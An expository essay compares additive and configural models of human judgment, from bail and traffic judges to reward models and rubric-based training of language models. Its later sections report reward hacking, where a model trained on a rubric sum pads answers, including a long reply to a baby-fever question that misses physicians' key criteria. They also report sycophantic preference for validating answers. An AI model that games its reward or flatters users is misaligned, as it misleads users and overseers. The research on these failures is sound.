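The psychologist Mandeep Dhami proposed that courts decide bail with a short sequential rule called the matching heuristic. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested it on bail decisions by magistrates in England. In one court, the rule had three steps:

1. If the prosecution opposed bail or asked for conditions, predict a punitive decision and stop.
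2. Otherwise, if a previous court had imposed conditions or custody, predict a punitive decision and stop.
3. Otherwise, predict a punitive decision if the police had imposed conditions or custody, and unconditional bail if they had not.

To build such a rule, a researcher finds the critical value of each cue, which is the value associated with punitive decisions. The researcher then ranks the cues by how often cases with the critical value led to a punitive decision, and chooses the number of cues that best predicts the decisions. Dhami found that the resulting rule predicted decisions better than a weighted sum of all the cues.

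A weighted sum can reproduce the rule exactly, as it can with the pneumonia tree. It gives one point to each critical value and predicts a punitive decision if the total is at least one. So if the weighted sum did worse in this comparison, the reason must be how Dhami set its weights and cutoff, not that a weighted sum is the wrong kind of model.

The weights were indeed poor. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, explain that Dhami weighted each cue by the proportion of punitive decisions at its critical value. Suppose decisions are punitive in 30% of cases with one value of cue A and 50% with the other, and in 70% and 75% of cases with the two values of cue B. The punitive rate differs by 20 percentage points between the values of A and by only 5 between the values of B, yet A gets a weight of .50 and B gets .75. Another psychologist, Arndt Bröder,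 objected that Dhami allowed the number of cues to vary in the matching heuristic but used all of them in the weighted sum.

### Two traffic judges

Leiser and Schatzberg tried to make the comparison fairer. They coded 639 files from two judges in an Israeli traffic court. For each case, they added up the fine, licence suspension and prison term, then split the totals at the median into punitive and nonpunitive sentences. They tried several ways of building each model, including a weighted sum with no preset number of cues. In each of 50 runs, they fitted the models to a random half of the cases and tested them on the other half.

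The best versions of the two models did not differ significantly in accuracy. The matching heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, while the weighted sum used between six and nine when the number of cues was not fixed. When Leiser and Schatzberg defined critical values as Dhami had, the weighted sum was significantly better.

Neither model described the judges well, though. The versions of the matching heuristic predicted between 57% and 61% of sentences on average, when guessing would get 50%. Because both models failed to explain most of what the judges did, the tie between them is weak evidence about whether judges stop at the first bad sign or weigh everything. The matching heuristic often uses only one cue and doesn't combine cues, so its success can't be evidence of configural judgment. Some of the poor fit may come from the coding, because the researchers counted the three parts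 of the punishment equally and acknowledged that the judges probably did not.

Judge B's sentences showed no sign of configural judgment, but Judge A's did. The table shows what proportion of Judge A's defendants received a punitive sentence, with approximate numbers of defendants calculated from the published percentages.

| | Present in court | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish defendants | 45% of 200 | 49% of 71 |
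| Arab defendants | 46% of 41 | 89% of 28 |

Staying away from court made a difference of 4 percentage points for Jewish defendants and 43 for Arab defendants. The 39-point gap has a standard error of about 12, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance if the researchers had tested only this pair of cues. But they tried various sets of cues and reported the best. The defendants in the four groups may also have differed in their offences, since the table holds nothing else constant.

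Adding interactions to the matching heuristic raised its average accuracy from 59% to 60%. As with Brown and Solomon's auditors, a pattern can matter a great deal in one kind of case but barely change the overall fit. If the pattern is real, it affected the 28 absent Arab defendants, and it would also show that an expert's configural judgment need not reflect skill.

### Machine learning on New York bail decisions

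*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used far more data, covering 758,027 defendants in New York City. The researchers used machine learning to predict whether a defendant would fail to return to court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Their method combined many small decision trees. A tree can use one fact differently depending on another, so the researchers did not have to choose in advance which interactions to include.

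Comparing such predictions with the judges' decisions is difficult because no one can observe whether jailed defendants would have missed a court date if released. If judges detain people for good reasons that the records don't show, estimates based on released defendants with the same records will understate the risk of releasing the detained ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by relying on the more or less random way New York assigned cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researcher has the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80, the same number as the stricter judge released. Everyone in both groups of 80 was actually released, so their outcomes are known and the researcher doesn't have to guess what a detained person would have done.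 If seven of the algorithm's 80 miss court and ten of the stricter judge's 80 do, the algorithm has chosen better.

The method shows what happens when an algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge did, but not what would happen if it released people whom that judge jailed. It also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting risks that the records don't show. To simulate an algorithm that decided every case, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate outcomes for defendants whom judges had jailed. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

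That algorithm predicted the outcome, so its advantage is like that of Goldberg's formula over Meehl's clinicians. Kleinberg and colleagues also modelled the judges' own decisions, which is closer to bootstrapping. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan's *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), this work showed that a model of the judge can outperform the judge.

This result is stronger with a flexible model than it would be with a weighted sum. When Goldberg's linear models were more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians could still reply that a weighted sum had left out their valid configural rules. A flexible model can capture any configural use of the recorded facts that judges share and apply consistently. It mainly leaves out inconsistency and responses to facts that aren't in the records. If the model is still more accurate than the judges, what it leaves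 out must have lowered their accuracy overall.

Some of the unrecorded facts may still have helped the judges, but less than inconsistency hurt them. A model fitted to many judges together also removes disagreements between them, as averaging the clinicians did, so pooling may explain some of the gain. The result alone doesn't show how much the judges used interactions. To find out, a researcher would have to fit a weighted sum to the same decisions and see how much worse it did.

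Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates. The economist Ashesh Rambachan, who analysed the same number of New York decisions, allowed for this. He asked whether any private information and any plausible view of the harms of jailing and releasing people could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions of risk. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes the finding that at least 32% of the city's judges failed a test of this kind. Their mistakes could come from the weights they gave to single facts as easily as from how they combined those facts.

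### Photographs as an unlisted cue

Ludwig and Mullainathan looked for factors that influence bail judges' decisions but that nobody had listed. They collected records and mug shots from arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and 2020, where judges detained about 23% of defendants. They trained one model to predict detention from age, gender, the current charge and the criminal record, and another to predict it from the pixels of the mug shot alone.

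Much of what judges do is hard to predict, but the photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in detention that the researchers could predict. The quarter of defendants whose faces gave the highest predicted risk of detention were jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points. Age, gender, race, skin colour and ratings of traits such as trustworthiness explained little of the photograph's predictive power.

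To find out what the model had learned, the researchers used it to alter a face in two directions, producing a pair of synthetic images that differed mainly in predicted detention. Participants guessed which image in each pair had the higher prediction, were told whether they were right, and reached nearly 70% accuracy. They then described the difference in words. A second group rated real mug shots for the feature the first group had named, so the researchers could check whether it predicted judges' decisions. The researchers then repeated the procedure, holding that feature constant, to find another.

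The first feature was how well groomed the defendant looked, and the second was how heavy or wide the face was. Judges released defendants more often when they looked well groomed, and also when they had heavier faces. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming and by 7 points for heaviness. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

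This doesn't prove that the judges reacted to grooming, because they also heard from lawyers and police, whose statements may have contained something that correlates with an untidy appearance. But the researchers found that laypeople making hypothetical bail decisions were more likely to detain the same face when it looked less groomed or less heavy. They tentatively concluded that the face predicted detention because judges made mistakes, not because it revealed a defendant's risk.

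Grooming is a new cue, but the judges would be using it configurally only if its weight depended on the charge or the record. Ludwig and Mullainathan took a weighted average of the predictions from the face and the record, and several more complex combinations did no better. This gives no sign that the face changed how the judges weighed the record, though the comparison could have missed a small interaction.

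Within the photograph, however, the effects of individual pixels are almost never additive, because a dark pixel may belong to a beard, a bruise or a shadow, depending on the pixels around it. Whether a judgment counts as configural therefore depends on what the researcher treats as a cue. The same decision can be highly configural in the pixels and nearly additive in two summaries, one of the face and one of the record.

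### How many cases an interaction needs

Small studies may fail to find interactions simply because they have too few cases. In a factorial design where every cue has two values, the standard error of an effect is 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings around the model's predictions and n is the number of cases. The formula is the same for main effects and interactions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the 5% level, a researcher therefore needs about:

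n = 31 × (σ/d)²

Detecting an effect half the size of σ takes about 125 cases. Detecting an interaction a fifth as large as that effect takes about 3,100. For Slovic's Broker A, the interaction between yield and profit margins was roughly a fifth as large as his strongest main effect.

Ordinary cases make this harder because some combinations are rare, as with Psychologist D's paired scales. Judge A's files included ten young Arab defendants, seven of whom received punitive sentences. The true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so we can learn very little from the files about how Judge A treated this group. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. Slovic's 11 cues form 55 pairs and 165 sets of three.

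Large court databases get enough cases mostly by pooling many judges, and pooling can create interactions that no judge used. Suppose one judge is harsh on drug charges and hears mostly repeat offenders, while another is lenient on drug charges and hears mostly first offenders. In the pooled data, a drug charge will seem to matter more for repeat offenders, even if each judge just adds up the facts. Assigning cases to judges at random largely prevents this.

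Flexible models don't automatically show which interactions they use, either. *Understanding psychiatric-legal disagreements in not criminally responsible on account of mental disorder* describes a model that predicted when legal decisions would differ from psychiatrists' recommendations. The model's third most important predictor was whether the defence lawyer had asked for unconditional release. Such rankings usually combine a predictor's separate effect with the effects of any interactions it has with other predictors, so a high rank is not evidence of configural judgment.

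*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021) showed how much the number of cases can matter. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected laypeople's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment on risky choice. They then trained neural networks, some of which had to value each gamble separately, while others could let the value of one gamble depend on the other.

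The restricted networks predicted new choices better when there was little data, because the freer networks fitted noise, but the freer networks predicted better once there was enough data. Someone who had stopped after a few hundred pairs could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that people value each gamble separately.

The same caution applies to the quadratic model that Wiggins and Hoffman fitted to the judgments of Meehl's clinicians. The number of profiles, as well as the way the clinicians judged them, may explain why the model did little better than a weighted sum.

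## How much of human preference data a weighted list of features explains

Companies that build chatbots collect far more human judgments than Slovic or Goldberg could. They show people, called annotators, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The annotators are the judges, and features of an answer, such as its length or tone, are the cues. Developers fit a reward model to the choices. With so many choices, researchers can compare a short weighted list of features with a model that can use anything in the text.

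### From choices to a score

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, r. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, give the standard equation for training one:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If the two scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A. If A's score is 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

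Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a final layer that computes a weighted sum of its internal features:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

This weighted sum has the same form as Hoffman's linear model of a judge, but it may have thousands of features, and a network has computed each one from the whole text. A single feature might therefore respond to a joke only when the user's question was lighthearted. As with the pixels in the mug shots, whether a judgment looks linear depends on what the researcher treats as a cue. A more informative test is how well a weighted sum predicts preferences using only features that people can name.

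Restricting a model to a few named features can even improve its predictions when it has few choices to learn from. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) modelled individual people's choices about moral dilemmas and films. Models limited to ten named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth, predicted new choices better than models limited to random combinations of the network's features.

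Both answers respond to the same prompt, so any part of r that depends on the prompt alone cancels out in the training equation. The prompt can therefore affect the predicted choice only by changing how much the features of the answers count. Leaving the prompt out of the model gives each feature the same weight whatever the user asked.

### Thirty-two features against a full reward model

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared named features with full reward models on widely used preference datasets. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair of answers.

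A small network called a sparse autoencoder reduced each difference to 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A language model used examples to describe each feature in words, such as refusing the user's request or giving advice without asking a clarifying question. A logistic regression, which is the training equation with a weighted sum of the features as r, then predicted the annotators' choices.

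For comparison, the researchers trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the same choices. A version with 8 billion generally did no better. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that the model assigns A a higher probability of being chosen in a random pair where the annotator chose A than in a random pair where the annotator chose B. Guessing gives an AUC of .5.

| Data set | 32 features | Weighted sum of the whole embedding | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing that the 32 features recover |
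|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | .700 | .712 | .716 | 93% |
| PRISM | .671 | .674 | .722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | .687 | .711 | .769 | 70% |
| Reddit | .717 | .770 | .833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | .587 | .647 | .789 | 30% |
| Average | .672 | .703 | .766 | 67% |

On LMArena, where chatbot users vote for the better answer, the 32 features predicted votes nearly as well as the reward model did. On HH-RLHF, where annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness, the features failed to predict most of what the reward model could.

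The weighted sum of the whole embedding closes about a third of the average gap, so that third comes from linear information that the 32 features left out. The rest could come from interactions, or from information that the embeddings lack, such as whether a statement is true.

Movva and colleagues tested one kind of interaction by adding terms that combined the prompt with the answer. The average AUC rose only from .717 to .726. On HH-RLHF it rose from .647 to .674, which is about a fifth of the gap to the reward model. The prompt therefore changes how much some features count, but these terms explain only a small part of the gap. They could have missed more complicated interactions, as the quadratic model missed some of Rorer's programmed rules.

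A fixed weight can also mislead when a feature's value depends on the question. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain this. Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what these users had asked. If the same annotators would welcome it in an answer about reducing waste, their judgments are configural, and a model with a fixed weight would wrongly penalise it there.

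Some features made an answer more likely to win in one data set and less likely in another. Flippant jokes, for example, helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Different people made the choices in these data sets, so the reversal may reflect a difference in taste between groups rather than an interaction between features in anyone's judgment. Tastes also differ within a data set. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

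### Features that already contain an interaction

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), came much closer to matching a reward model on HH-RLHF. Its logistic regression on 23 features, scored by a language model, predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model predicted about 72%. The regression therefore achieved nearly all of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

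The two results are not directly comparable, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objective answers, measured AUC instead of accuracy, and used a different reward model. The features also differed. One of the most predictive features in the 2023 study was whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, which can't be judged from the answer alone because the same sentence about taxes can agree with one user and contradict another. That feature already combines the user's beliefs with the answer's content, so a regression that only adds features together can still use it.

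*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined agreement with users in three sets of preference data, including HH-RLHF. On average, the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating, but this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Its size, and even its direction, could depend on whether the user's claim was valid. When it does, agreement and validity interact, but a weighted sum can handle the interaction if one cue already combines the two. The signs that Norman's radiologists reported were cues of this kind, because they already reflected the patient's history.

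Go and colleagues built a reward model from features of this kind. A language model scored each answer on 13 qualities, including relevance and factuality, and a logistic regression weighted these scores and the answer's length. They used the reward model to pick the best of 16 candidate answers to each prompt from HH-RLHF. Another language model, Claude, then compared the chosen answer with a random one from the same 16.

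Claude preferred the chosen answer 81% of the time when GPT-3.5 scored the named features, and 74% when a smaller model, Flan-T5, scored them. A conventional reward model built on Flan-T5 reached 59%. Scoring the named features seems to have been a better way to select answers, at least by Claude's standards. But the test measured Claude's preferences, so it can't show how much of the human preference data the features explain.

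### Weights that depend on the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the weights change with the prompt. Their model scores an answer on 19 qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety, while a separate network reads the prompt and sets the weights:

r = Σ gᵢ(prompt) × qᵢ(prompt, answer)

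Here qᵢ is the score for one quality, corrected for length, and gᵢ is its weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Wang and colleagues reasoned that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, but much less when a user wants help with a math problem.

Suppose answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and answer B scores 2 and 4. The table uses invented weights for two kinds of prompt.

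| Prompt | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | .8 | .2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Potentially dangerous | .2 | .8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The preferred answer changes even though the helpfulness and safety scores do not, so no fixed pair of weights could produce both results. The rule is configural because the prompt determines how much the other cues count, much as Edgell's students used one flu symptom to decide which of the others to rely on. Being safer never lowers an answer's score, so this isn't a crossover interaction. For any one prompt, the rule is an ordinary weighted sum of the quality scores.

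The model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. A conventional reward model built on the same language model scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from difficult conversations and reasoning problems, while the score for ordinary conversations fell slightly. However, Wang and colleagues did not compare the model with a version that had fixed weights. The model had also learned from detailed ratings of the 19 qualities, which could explain the improvement even if varying the weights did not help.

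### Interactions or missing features

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether named features fail to fully explain preferences because a weighted sum combines them badly or because the list is incomplete. They also studied experts, whose standards ordinary annotators may not share. Their 42 tasks used choices people had made while working or reading, such as whether reviewers accepted a paper, whether an examiner granted a patent, and which stories readers voted for.

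Several algorithms proposed criteria for each task. The researchers turned each criterion into a computer program or an instruction for a language model, which scored the full text. They then compared a model that used only these scores with a full model that also read the text.

Eight criteria predicted readers' votes on short stories with an AUC of .607, and 144 criteria reached .665. The researchers estimated that adding more criteria would raise this only to .668. The full model reached .792, so the 144 criteria recovered about 57% of its gain over guessing.

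Spangher and colleagues tried combining the criteria with decision trees, neural networks and products of pairs of criteria, but none of these changed the accuracy on new cases. They also fitted separate models to different subfields so that the weights could depend on the kind of text. For the stories, the gap was .126 with separate models and .124 with a single model.

They then used the criteria to predict the full model's scores. If the full model were only combining the same criteria better, the predictions should have been accurate, but their rank correlation with the actual scores was .56. The part of the full model's scores that the criteria could not predict accounted for 85% of the gap on the stories. Most of the gap therefore came from information the criteria did not contain.

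That information may depend on a configural reading of the text. Two people examined texts that scored high on the full model but not on the criteria, and they often noticed a twist, or a new idea or style. A sentence is a twist only because of what comes before it. The tests rule out large interactions among the listed criteria, but not among the words. Some of the full model's advantage was also spurious. Correcting for clues unrelated to quality lowered its AUC on the stories from .79 towards .73, though Spangher and colleagues still credited it with 34% to 43% of the predictable preference beyond the criteria.

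In academic peer review, the criteria recovered 64% of the full model's gain in predicting prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. When the two models picked different papers from a group, the full model picked the one reviewers had accepted about twice as often as the criteria model did. Across all the fields, however, named criteria explained selections by editors and prize juries best and votes by large communities worst. For creative writing, the criteria did as well as the full model at predicting which stories appeared on best-of lists. If experts relied more than other people on judgments they could not put into words, we would expect named criteria to explain experts' selections less well than community votes.

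Other recent studies also suggest that the choice of features matters more than how a model combines them. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) used a method that can fit any rule under which a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall judgment. In its real-world data, much of the variability could not be explained by any function of the criteria scores, linear or not. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria fixed and changed only how they were weighted and grouped, which brought no consistent benefit. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), a logistic regression on named features predicted which of two replies had persuaded a reader about as well as the best methods did.

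*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested interactions among four two-valued features, including how urgent a piece of writing was and how much effort it took. The four features predicted 59.7% of users' preferences, and adding the six pairwise products changed this to 59.5%. In one of the models, a random forest, the products still received 61.7% of the feature importance. This is poor evidence of configural judgment, because effort appears in three of the products and importance for the same information can be assigned to any of them. Comparing accuracies is also an imperfect test, because a random forest can build interactions from the four original features.

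### Agreement between annotators as a ceiling

Annotators are inconsistent, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices, as it did for models of Hoffman's judges. This inconsistency does not explain why a full reward model predicts more held-out choices correctly than a weighted list of features, because both models are tested on the same choices.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could be off by ten points.

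A model can be more accurate than such a figure suggests. Suppose a person has a real preference in every pair and chooses accordingly with probability p. Two choices on the same pair then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is .8, the two choices agree 68% of the time, but a perfect model of the person's real preferences would predict 80% of the choices. This is Hoffman's square-root correction in another form. Agreement of 68% corresponds to a correlation of .36 between the two sets of choices, and its square root, .6, corresponds to 80% accuracy.

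The ceiling is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in a few kinds of pairs. If the person always chose the same answer in 36% of pairs and had no preference in the rest, agreement would again be 68%, but no model could predict more than 68% of the choices. Without further information, the ceiling could be anywhere from 68% to 80%.

*TripScore* (2025) applies a similar correction to ratings of travel plans. Annotators chose from three possible answers and agreed with one another 71.7% of the time, which implies a ceiling of 83.9%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared research reports and agreed on 71.4% of pairs. The paper treats this uncorrected figure as a practical upper bound. A model that wrote separate criteria for each query reached 65.7%, but the ceiling for predicting one expert's choices could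 be as high as 83%, so there may be much more left to explain than that bound implies.

In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers compared each pair of AI-generated designs. Existing models trained to predict people's preferences among images matched the designers' majority choice at most 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, even though one of them had learned from more than 640,000 human comparisons. A small model trained on the designers' own choices did better, at 61%.

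The small model was already about as accurate as a single designer, who matches the majority of the other four only about 60% of the time in the published vote splits, with ties counted as half. Zhu and colleagues put a designer's accuracy at 74%, well above the small model's, but their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority, so designers who chose at random would score 69%. The study can't show how designers combine typography, colour and other qualities into an overall preference, because they judged each quality on a different set of prompts.

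Inconsistency can also distort the data in a particular direction. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model can learn such patterns, including annotators' reactions to wording or answer order, and would then predict their choices more accurately without representing their values any better.

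## Rubrics and learned reward models as training targets

A model can predict people's judgments well and still be a poor target for training, because training changes the answers being scored. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model or other grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make the high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, its answers may be unlike any that people judged when developers built the reward model. Goldberg did not face this problem when he modelled the clinicians who rated Meehl's 861 patients, because his modelling had no effect on the patients.

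### An illustration with three scores

An invented example using the lowest-score rule from Rorer's simulation can illustrate the problem. Suppose a judge rates each answer by the lowest of its three scores, each from 0 to 3, and a developer uses the sum of the scores as the reward. Over all 64 combinations of scores, the sum correlates at .74 with the judge's ratings, close to the .75 that Rorer reported. In 1,158 pairs of combinations, the judge rates one answer higher than the other. The sum ranks the answers in the same order as the judge does in 984 of these pairs, ties them in 108, and reverses the order in only 66.

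One of the reversed pairs is (3, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 1). The first answer's scores sum to 6 and the second's to 5, but the judge rates the first 0 and the second 1. Suppose the language model can use six units of effort on an answer, and each point takes one unit on the first two scores but two units on the third. The highest sum it can reach is 6, and only (3, 3, 0) achieves it. Training on the sum would lead to an answer with the judge's lowest possible rating, even though (2, 2, 1) takes the same effort.

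The sum fails here because one score is harder to raise than the others. With unlimited effort, training on either the sum or the judge's own ratings would lead to (3, 3, 3). The failure may not show up in ordinary data, because answers like (3, 3, 0) are rare when the three scores are positively correlated.

### Training on a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. In rubric-based training, a language model acting as a grader usually checks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

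R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. Hoffman fitted his weights to a judge's ratings, but whoever writes a rubric usually chooses its weights.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared this sum with a single overall score from a model grader that had the same rubric. Language models wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts from reference answers. In the sum, essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones .7, optional ones .3, and those about avoiding a likely mistake .9. The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

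Training on the overall score gave the best results. A model trained this way did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on a multiple-choice science test than one trained on scores from a grader that had no rubric. HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026).

A grader that gives one overall score can let one criterion change how much another counts, which a fixed sum cannot do. Gunjal and colleagues did not test whether their grader did this, and it may simply have weighted the criteria better. In a separate comparison, however, the trained model scored 38.8% without labels marking criteria as essential or optional and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. As with Dawes's equal weights, choosing which criteria to include seems to have mattered more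 than choosing how to weight them.

### Easy points in place of the important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether a language model learns to exploit a weighted sum, much as in the illustration. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and had a model grader score its HealthBench answers on two measures. Coverage was the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

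| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for meeting a whole group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score based on the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

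Training on the sum raised coverage by about 5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only .9, about as much as a paraphrase changed it.

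Grouping the criteria changes this incentive. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the language model meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, independently of one another. When the scores are summed, improving any criterion by 10 percentage points adds the same amount to the average reward. If the group earns credit only when the answer meets all three, the chance of credit starts at 16.2%. Improving an easy criterion by 10 points raises it to 18.0%, while improving the hard one by 10 points raises it to 24.3%, a gain four and a half times as large. This is equivalent to the lowest-score rule, since the lowest of several yes-or-no scores is 1 only when all of them are.

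Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that summing them caused part of the loss. Strict grouping wasn't essential, since a version that gave partial credit within the rewritten groups reached 36.3. The single overall score did as well as any of these versions.

The effect of training on a weighted sum also varied by field. Appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in writing, so a weighted sum is not always a bad target.

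### Vetoes and prerequisites

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) combined the scores in other ways, using vetoes, interactions between pairs of criteria, and limits on how much an answer could gain from excelling on one criterion. The vetoes and interactions are configural, whereas each limit is a curvilinear use of a single score. One veto gave no reward to answers that opened by praising the user's question or that praised themselves.

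Huang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on just over 5,000 examples, using a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics. Its average score on seven tests, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions, rose from 65.3 to 70.5. They report that the veto prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training. But they did not train a comparison model on a plain sum, so the gain can't be attributed to these ways of combining scores.

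Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. Some criteria make sense only if an answer first meets another criterion. For example, an answer shouldn't earn full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. The researchers marked such prerequisites in each rubric and compared three rewards. The table gives average scores on three tests covering medical, writing and legal tasks.

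| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Reduced credit if a prerequisite is doubtful | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict rule did worse than the sum, probably because graders make mistakes. If a grader wrongly decides that an answer fails a prerequisite, the strict rule cancels all the credit that depends on it. Scoring a group of criteria as all-or-nothing has the same weakness. If a grader is right 90% of the time on each criterion and an answer meets all five criteria in a group, a sum gives the answer 90% of the credit on average, while an all-or-nothing rule gives it credit only 59% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

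The third reward softens the rule by multiplying the credit for a dependent criterion by:

q + (1 − q)λ

Here q is the estimated probability that the answer meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. Lv and colleagues set λ at .2 for a strong prerequisite. If the grader is 90% sure that an answer uses evidence but only 50% sure that its facts are right, the credit for using evidence is .9 × (.5 + .5 × .2), or .54. The weighted sum would give .9. This rule is still configural, because the value of using evidence depends on whether the facts are right, but one doubtful verdict no longer determines the whole result.

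In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) instead treat the grader's verdicts as evidence of an answer's underlying quality, and give more weight to criteria that better separate strong answers from weak ones. The standard item response model still combines the verdicts as a weighted sum, so even with better weights, easy points could make up for a vital omission.

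### Errors among the best answers

Training mostly concerns high-scoring answers, so mistakes about those answers matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked this out from a standard result. If training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, the probability of each answer ends up proportional to:

p₀ × e^(r/β)

In this formula, p₀ is the answer's original probability, r is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is .1, an answer with a reward of 1 gains about 148 times as much probability as one with a reward of .5.

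Two reward models can have the same correlation with true quality, the measure researchers use to judge how well a model predicts people's ratings, and still produce very different results in training. Suppose the true quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. One reward model ranks the worse half correctly but reverses the order of the better half, and a second reverses the worse half instead. Both correlate at .75 with true quality. With β at .1, a perfect reward would raise average quality from .50 to .90. The second reward model would also raise it to about .90, but the first would raise it to only .60.

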